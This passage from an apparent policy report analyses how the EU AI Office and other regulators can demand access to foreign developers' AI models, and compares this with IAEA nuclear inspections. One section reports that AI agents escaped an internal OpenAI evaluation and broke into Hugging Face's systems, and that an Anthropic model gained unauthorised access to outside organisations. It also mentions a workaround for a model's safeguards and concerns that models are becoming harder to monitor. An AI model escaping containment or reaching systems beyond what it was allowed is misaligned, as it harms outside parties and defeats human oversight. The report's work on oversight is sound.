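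In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not publicly ordered access to any model under Article 92 by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Unnamed people cited in the same report said formal proceedings could open in December or January. That would be a step towards a possible fine, and the Commission does not have to demand model access first.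 ENISA tests models from both companies, but under agreements with them.

The lack of an access order is not strong evidence that the power is weak. The Commission must find the information it received insufficient before it can evaluate a model to check compliance, and it was still reading the replies. But the delay is long compared with the fastest voluntary access. More than three months after the first requests, the office had not publicly concluded any of them.

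Enforcement of the DSA suggests that fines, if they come, could take much longer. The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still changed how platforms behaved, because firms saw that the Commission was willing to use its powers.

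### Whether the powers are excessive

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, objects that the access the Commission can demand is disproportionate. The objection has some force, because the Act mentions APIs and source code, while the implementing regulation extends to weights and employee-level access. An office that held copies of several leading developers' weights would also be an attractive target for spies.

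The regulation lists what the Commission *may* demand and requires it to choose access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Evaluators can work with the weights on the developer's own servers, so the Commission does not necessarily need a copy. The regulation does not rule out demanding one, however, and a developer would have to go to court to prevent an unnecessary copy.

Research on evaluation methods supports each side in different cases. Goyal and colleagues' probes needed only one layer of a model to detect lies, so that purpose would hardly justify a demand for everything. But evaluators may need fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities, and an office limited to an API might wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Proportionality is easier to judge for a particular request than for the whole list, but there has been no request for access so far.

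### Whether the office is too weak

By contrast, an open letter to EU leaders asks the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It was signed by three civil-society organisations that work on AI policy and safety (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue, Uuk reports, that the Act's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its own tests found.

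Much of the concern is about staffing. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández. An earlier Pour Demain report, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. People outside the safety unit may also work on these models, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large. Christoph adds that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and that a package of amendments then under negotiation would also make the office responsible for some AI products.

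The Commission replies that it has "established the structures and competencies needed" to enforce the Act. It can also draw on the scientific panel, ENISA and outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office has opened a whistleblower channel, through which it could learn what developers leave out of their answers. In September Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

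The first requests show that the office can write to dozens of firms within weeks and follow up on poor answers, but they give much less evidence about whether it can test a model itself. Lawyers and some engineers can read the replies, but running an evaluation with employee-level access takes people who could do a developer's own testing, and the office has to compete with developers to hire them. Outside experts could do some of this work, but the Commission would still need enough skilled staff to decide what to ask for, notice when a developer has held something back, and defend its conclusions in court.

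## How a regulator reaches a developer based abroad

The EU's AI Office cannot enter a developer's buildings in San Francisco, so it depends on the developer's links to the EU. A link can be a product on sale in the EU, a representative the developer must appoint, or a subsidiary, staff or money within reach of European courts.

### A product on the market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free. A Californian developer that sells a bank in Lyon API access to such a model therefore has the same duty to answer the AI Office's questions as Mistral, which is based in France.

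This link alone lets the Commission make demands and impose fines, but it does not help the Commission collect the fines. If the developer has nothing else in Europe, the main sanction left is to keep the model from European customers.

### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires developers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer reasoned requests from the AI Office. The office may write to the representative instead of the developer, so it can still make a request if the developer does not respond.

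The office can get some documents from the representative in Europe, but not the model. The Act does not require the representative to hold the weights or be able to run the model, and the representative may be an outside firm that does this work for several developers. The Commission's fines under these rules fall on the developer, so the Commission has little to threaten a representative with.

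A representative must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. This warns the office, but the office may lose its contact in Europe just as the developer starts refusing access. Selling the model without a representative would presumably be a further breach. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone may download, do not need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

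### Subsidiaries, staff and data

The Commission can collect a fine from a foreign developer that has property in the EU. National authorities enforce the Commission's fines much as they enforce civil judgments, so they could seize the developer's bank accounts or its shares in a European subsidiary. The subsidiary's own money is harder to reach, because the subsidiary is legally a separate company and the AI Act's fines fall on the "provider". EU competition law avoids this problem by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking". The courts have not decided whether the AI Act allows the same.

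A subsidiary also has staff and computers, through which a regulator may be able to reach data held elsewhere. The European Commission tried this with Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law against foreign state support that distorts competition in the EU. In April 2024 its officials inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch premises and asked for several employees' mailboxes. The employees were all Chinese citizens, and their emails were on the parent company's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive Dawn Raid Powers* (2024). Nuctech refused. The Commission can fine a firm up to 1% of its annual turnover for hindering such an inspection, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*.

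The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. According to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), their main arguments were that international law barred the Commission from forcing them to hand over documents stored outside the EU, that the Commission could not demand data they could not open themselves, and that Chinese law prohibited the transfer.

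On 12 August 2024, the court's president refused to suspend the decision. According to a Lexis+ case note, he noted that the Commission commonly sends inspection decisions to firms that operate in the EU but are incorporated elsewhere. A commentary on an NYU blog adds that he saw no evidence that the subsidiaries could not access the data. The Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal in March 2025 (Hirst and Crofts, 2025, *Nuctech sees EU top court reject interim block on subsidy raid*).

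These were interim orders, which do not settle the law. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026, two years after the inspection, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech. The Commission had already opened an in-depth investigation of the company in December 2025.

If the president's reasoning holds, a developer cannot put its records beyond the Commission's reach by storing them in Virginia. The reasoning would help less with model weights. Nuctech's subsidiaries had a weak claim that they lacked access, because their employees used their mailboxes from Poland and the Netherlands, as staff of many multinationals do. A European sales office probably cannot access its parent's weights, so a regulator that wants them would have to address its demand to the parent.

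### Demands addressed to a foreign parent

Two British cases about demands to a foreign parent company had opposite outcomes. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company, over suspected bribery. When senior officers of the parent came to London for a meeting, the SFO handed one of them a notice demanding documents that the parent held abroad. Ignoring such a notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

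In February 2021, the UK Supreme Court quashed a Serious Fraud Office (SFO) notice demanding documents from KBR's American parent company. British courts presume that Parliament does not legislate for foreigners' conduct abroad unless a statute's wording or purpose shows otherwise, and the court found neither in the SFO's 1987 statute. The parent had never carried on business in Britain. Parliament had also created a separate system for requesting evidence from other governments, with safeguards that a direct demand would bypass. A lower court had allowed notices to foreign companies with a "sufficient connection" to Britain, but the Supreme Court refused to add that test to the statute. The SFO could still make a British company produce documents that the company kept overseas.

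The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had more success against BMW and Volkswagen. In 2022 it was investigating whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles, and it demanded information from the German parent companies as well as their British subsidiaries. The parents refused, and the CMA fined BMW £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. The carmakers won in 2023, partly because of the KBR ruling, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in January 2024.

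The Court of Appeal reasoned that competition law applies to undertakings, and that an undertaking can include companies in several countries. The statute also prohibits agreements made abroad that firms carry out in Britain, and the court thought Parliament could hardly have meant the CMA to police those agreements while firms could hide the evidence by keeping it overseas. Later in 2024 Parliament removed most of the remaining doubt by giving the CMA express power to send demands for information abroad. BMW and Volkswagen were among the carmakers that settled the case in 2025.

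The CMA and SFO rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were interpreting different statutes, and refusing the CMA led to a civil penalty while refusing the SFO was a crime. The EU AI Act avoids most of this argument by expressly covering developers in other countries. A British AI law without such wording would face the presumption that defeated the SFO. Litigation is also slow, and the CMA waited nearly two years for a ruling that it could demand the information.

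### American courts and evidence abroad

American courts have long ordered foreign companies to produce evidence held in their own countries. After a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, the injured people sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for help obtaining evidence, and that French criminal law barred them from answering the plaintiffs' requests directly.

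In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that using the Hague Evidence Convention was optional. The French companies in the case were subject to the Iowa court's jurisdiction, so the court could use its ordinary rules to demand documents held in France, and French law did not remove this power. Before ordering this, judges had to weigh the foreign country's interests, the importance of the documents, how specific the request was, where the documents came from and whether there was another way to get them. Four of the nine justices would have required litigants to try the Convention first in most cases.

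Courts have since applied similar balancing to government investigations. In a 2019 ruling published as *In re Sealed Case*, a federal appeals court upheld contempt penalties of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation into North Korea's finances. Two of the banks had branches in the United States. The third had only accounts at American banks, which it used for dollar payments, and the statute behind the demand let the government have those accounts closed. An American regulator could make a similar argument against a Chinese developer with American customers, but Congress would first have to give the regulator the power to demand the records.

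### A developer with nothing in the country

Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how little a fine can achieve alone. The French data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for not complying with the first decision. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It may well be right about American courts, because the statutes that require courts in California and most other states to recognise foreign judgments exclude fines.

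A regulator can still act against people and firms on its own territory. It can bar local companies from selling the model, or pursue managers who travel there. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that builds a model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. That company could be fined, but it would have few of the records the AI Office wanted.

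A developer that leaves a market also loses its customers there, and it may cooperate with the regulator to win them back. In March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and controls that the authority had asked for.

### The agents that escaped in summer 2026

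On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from one of its internal evaluations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models behind the attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Constantin reports that, in a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

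According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. A regulator with access to the test records might have learned of the problem two months before the break-in. But the AI Office could not yet demand records in May, and the companies may respond to its later requests by arguing that testing is still outside its powers.

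### Whether the Act covers models before release

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on its text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's commentary reads these provisions together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", and argues that the duties to document a model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents all begin with release.

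The Act also appears to exclude internal use of general-purpose models. It covers AI systems, meaning complete products built around a model, when they are put into service, and this includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. Article 2 does not mention putting general-purpose models into service. California's SB 53 shows that legislators can cover internal use expressly, since it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

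*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the EU AI Act can apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it. A model needs tools, permissions and software around it to do useful work inside a company, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. If staff in the EU use that system, the developer has arguably put it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The developer would then have to meet the Act's duties for that model.

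Pistillo adds that the opposite reading is odd because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of a system built on a weak, specialised model but not of one built on its most capable general-purpose model, which is more dangerous.

This argument has several weak points. The system must be for use "in the Union", and it is unclear what that requires of a Californian company whose researchers are mostly in California. The same recital also exempts a developer's use of its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Developers would rely on this exemption, but it fits badly when a model writes the code for the next commercial model. A recital can also help a court interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them.

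Developers may also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and research that serves a product. On his reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that makes a developer's training runs more efficient. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research as scientific.

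Even if Pistillo is right about internal use, his argument does not settle whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because he accepts that testing before any deployment is probably outside it. Another argument for including them is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the incidents involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI had intended its testing to stay inside one. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the provision applied to a model that escapes.

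The better argument for coverage may be that one of the models was already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a developer's further development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so switching off the safeguards for a test would not create a new, unreleased model. This helps the AI Office's case on GPT-5.6 Sol if Arnold and Llerena's description is right, though MLex describes the models as unreleased. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

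For most models, the exemption would only delay access. According to Pistillo, METR estimated in early 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Once a model with systemic risk is released, the developer's duty to assess and reduce those risks covers the model's whole life, including development, so the AI Office can ask what happened in testing. By then it may be too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If the developer never releases the model and the narrow reading is correct, the office may never be entitled to ask. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are already debating whether to amend the Act.

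## What the developer's home government can demand or forbid

A developer's home government can use its authority over the firm to examine a model, or to stop anyone else from examining it. In 2026 the United States found it much easier to block others' access than to examine a model itself. No federal AI statute let it order Anthropic to submit a model for testing, but a single letter from the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user.

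### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of classified tests. The order requires safeguards for the developer's secrets. It states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026).

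The order contains no penalty for developers that decline, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those developers may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners for other models. The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline but did not release it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so outsiders could not see what access developers had agreed to give.

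The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also works by agreement, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The June order gave CAISI no role, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

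The White House went further on 29 September with a second order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Within days, Trump had put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Congress has passed no statute that punishes a developer for missing that deadline. But *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, so refusing is probably harder than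 the June order's wording suggests.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, which the EU's AI Office cannot do under the AI Act. But Congress wrote the 1950 law during the Korean War to secure defence supplies, and a court might not accept it as a basis for routine testing of commercial models.

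### What California and New York require

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

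New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law obliges a developer to let officials test its model. California's legislators considered compulsory outside audits for SB 53 but dropped them before the final vote. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules centred on writing and publishing safety frameworks. Foreign governments can read the published documents just as Californians can, but they do not automatically get the incident reports or the summaries on internal use, which California exempts from its public-records law.

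### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would each go beyond developers' self-reporting by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

The most detailed public text is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly independent audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a government-licensed private verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records and assessments at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic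 risk.

Breaking these rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a refusal lasting 300 days would cost $300 million, roughly the largest single fine the EU could impose on a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. A developer that defied an emergency order to suspend a model would face up to $10 million a day and possible criminal charges. Such an order could cover internal use as well as release.

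The summary mentions access to records but not to the model itself, so a verifier's right to run its own tests might depend on the rules Commerce wrote for assessments. Trahan's November revision still relies on verifiers. It sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and private verifiers would again do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use would close a gap that the EU's AI Act arguably leaves open. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but note that most of its measures would start only after 18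 months. A developer might release several generations of models in that time.

These bills could reach foreign developers too. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. This would plausibly include a Chinese firm with American customers. The bill's definition of a verifier does not require the organisation to be American.

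The full audit reports, by contrast, would go only to Commerce, the Attorney General and the state attorneys general who opted in. A foreign regulator would get the redacted public version unless American officials chose to share more. All of this is also some way off. Sponsors of any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, and Trump could still veto the result.

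### Britain, China and South Korea

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has no statutory powers. It tests models with developers' agreement, an arrangement Levi and colleagues call "currently voluntary". The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. If Britain legislated, it would have more leverage than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its owner is American.

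Under Article 19 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider must cooperate when officials inspect it. It must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and give officials the technical and data support they need. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer the service. Providers of services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators have tested models by asking them politically sensitive questions.

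The Chinese measures cover only models that a developer has offered to the public in China, so, like the EU Act, they leave a gap before release. The regulator's remedy against foreign services that break the rules is to have them blocked.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials demand materials and enter a company's premises to examine its records when they suspect a violation. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign firms without an office in the country must appoint a local agent. On paper, this power is stronger than the AI Office's power over general-purpose models because it includes entry. But the maximum fine for disobeying a corrective order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A large American developer would therefore lose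 little money by refusing.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China.

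This letter was much broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

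Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter did not address Fable 5. The same day, at officials' request, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, after 18 days.

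The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the restriction. Lutnick relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that risk helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the risk had a factual basis, given what the models could do, but found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner in every country. The department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology.

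Treating API access as an export was the most doubtful step. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which implies that at least some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticised the controls as improvised, legally doubtful and lacking due process, although he wants Congress to regulate these models.

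### What such an order means for an outside evaluator

American export rules define a "foreign person" to include foreign governments and international organisations, as well as individuals who are not citizens, permanent residents or certain protected refugees. Under the June letter, ENISA, the UK institute and any future international AI agency would therefore have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 at all, even from within the United States, because the letter also covered foreigners there. An American evaluator such as METR would have had to keep any foreign staff off the work until the government named it as a trusted partner.

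The order also worked faster than any of the powers to demand access. It took effect within a day, without consultation, preliminary findings or a court. Wilfully violating the export-control statute is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so a developer's managers would be far more afraid of breaking it than of an EU fine that the company pays.

If Commerce sent a similar letter now, and the European Commission then ordered the developer to open its model under Article 92 of the AI Act, the developer could apply for a licence, and American officials would decide whether the Commission got access. The AI Act has no express exemption for a firm whose home state forbids it to comply, so the Commission could still fine the developer, although a court might well reduce the fine if the developer had applied for a licence and been refused. A threat to keep the model from European customers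 would carry little weight, since the export order would already have cut them off.

Documents are less exposed to export restrictions than models are. The June letter restricted the models, so a developer could probably still have sent test results and safety policies abroad. But a detailed account of how it trained the model might itself count as controlled technology.

### Blocking laws

Some states forbid firms to give certain information to foreign authorities, whether or not the information is dangerous. France passed such a law in 1968 to protect its shipping companies from American investigators, and widened it in 1980. It now prohibits anyone from requesting or handing over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and a fine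 of €18,000. If an American regulator wanted Mistral's training records for an investigation, Mistral would have to report the request to the French government. Since 2022 a government office has advised companies within a month on whether the law applies.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A company can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence in serious cases. A testing institute that asked DeepSeek for its training logs might argue that it was not a law-enforcement body, but a regulator with the power to impose fines would find that harder to argue. China had earlier kept American audit inspectors out, citing similar secrecy concerns.

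American courts do not treat these laws as a complete defence. They apply the balancing test from *Aérospatiale*, which includes whether the company really risks punishment at home. That risk looks small under the French law. Its only known conviction came in 2007, when a lawyer was fined €10,000 for seeking information for an American lawsuit, and American judges have often ordered French companies to produce documents anyway. In 2022 a federal court in California ordered the Chinese branch of a Swedish company to send its computers to the United States for inspection in a software-piracy case, rejecting its argument that China's data-protection law prevented this.

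These rulings work only against companies with business or lawsuits in the United States. An export-control order would probably carry more weight in court than the French law, because the United States regularly prosecutes people for breaking its export rules, and judges abroad could see that the developer faced a real risk of prosecution.

Both blocking laws allow for agreements between governments. The French prohibition is subject to treaties, and Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. Either country could therefore join an AI inspection agreement and let inspectors see the records without repealing its law, though a Chinese developer would still need its government's approval for each transfer the agreement did not cover.

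### Security against the ability to check

The security case for letting a home state forbid access is strongest for models like Mythos. Someone who obtained the unrestricted version of Mythos could use it to attack hospitals or power grids. The home government may also know from its intelligence agencies which foreign institutions have been hacked, and the developer may not. If a foreign evaluator lost control of the model, the developer's home country could be among the first victims.

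This supports restrictions on particular recipients and on copies of the weights, but it is a much weaker reason to ban all foreigners. The June letter applied the same restrictions to the UK institute, which had already tested Mythos Preview, as to a Russian intelligence service. It also barred people whom Anthropic had hired to build and secure the models, until Lutnick restored their access two weeks later. A government worried about theft could license vetted foreign testers to use the model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

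Other countries object that their citizens bear much of the risk. Criminals can use a stolen or jailbroken American model against a German hospital, and an agent that escapes from a test can break into servers anywhere. Hugging Face, the victim in July, was founded by French entrepreneurs and has staff in Paris. If Washington forbids foreign tests, these countries have to rely on US checks, which in June were voluntary and partly classified. The trusted partners of 26 June were American organisations, so foreign hospitals and power companies also had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find flaws in their systems.

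The seriousness of the objection depends largely on how the home state uses its own power to examine models. A foreign government might reasonably accept being denied access if American inspectors had compulsory access and shared their findings, as it already accepts other countries' safety approvals for some aircraft and medicines. It has much less reason to accept this when the home government can forbid access but cannot itself require it. The SAFE AI Act would partly correct this imbalance by putting government evaluators inside the companies, though American officials would still decide how much other countries learn.

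## How nuclear inspectors gain access under the IAEA Additional Protocol

Governments can forbid foreigners to examine a technology, but most have agreed to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The inspectors measure the material, compare it with what the state has reported, and look for anything the state has left out. This work, which the Agency calls safeguards, rests on up to three agreements, and a state must consent to each separately.

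### Three layers of consent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" with the IAEA. Inspectors therefore have no right of access under the treaty until the state has also concluded that agreement. The NPT allows 18 months for this, but some states have taken decades. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved terms for Equatorial Guinea in 1986, and the country still had no agreement in force at the end of 2025.

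Most of these agreements follow a standard IAEA text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. They are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state reports what material it has and where, and inspectors check the report.

On a routine inspection, inspectors may examine the facility's records and visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the Agency have agreed on. The full text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), also limits routine inspections to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice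 at most others, but they may make some routine visits unannounced.

Checks on declared facilities work well if the state has reported everything. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA concluded that it could achieve little more by improving its checks on declared facilities. It needed more information and access to more places, whether or not they contained nuclear material.

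In 1996 the IAEA began collecting environmental samples under its existing agreements with states. These samples, such as swabs from surfaces, can reveal microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Other measures required new legal authority, so in May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a model agreement for states to add to the one they already had.

Accepting the protocol is voluntary under the NPT, although the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) describes the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement together as the treaty's current verification standard. A state with a comprehensive agreement that accepts the protocol must accept all of its measures, while the five nuclear-weapon states can choose which to accept. The US protocol exempts places of direct national security significance, according to *Additional Protocol*,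 a set of answers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, and it entered into force in January 2009.

### What a state must declare

Article 2 requires a state to describe its nuclear industry as well as account for its nuclear material. It must supply a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it. It must report uranium mines, factories that make specialised equipment such as the rotor tubes for centrifuges, exports of listed equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls the work.

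The duty is weaker for private research. If a company studies uranium enrichment with its own money and without nuclear material, the state need only "make every reasonable effort" to tell the Agency about it, presumably because a government may not know about such work or have the power to demand details. An AI treaty with the same wording would be weakest where most of the important research takes place, since private companies train nearly all the leading models. The protocol also leaves out theoretical and basic scientific research, much as the EU's AI Act exempts models made solely for science.

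A state has 180 days from the protocol's entry into force to make its first declaration. It then updates most of the declaration by 15 May each year and reports exports every quarter. The Agency can ask the state to clarify or expand on any of this information.

Two annexes to the Protocol list the activities and equipment that states must report. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend these lists on the advice of an expert group, and the changes take effect four months later without ratification by states. An AI agreement would need such a procedure even more, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology.

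### When inspectors can ask for complementary access

Complementary access is the right to visit places beyond those open to ordinary inspections. Article 4 prohibits the Agency from using it to check the state's whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically". The grounds inspectors need to request access depend on the place.

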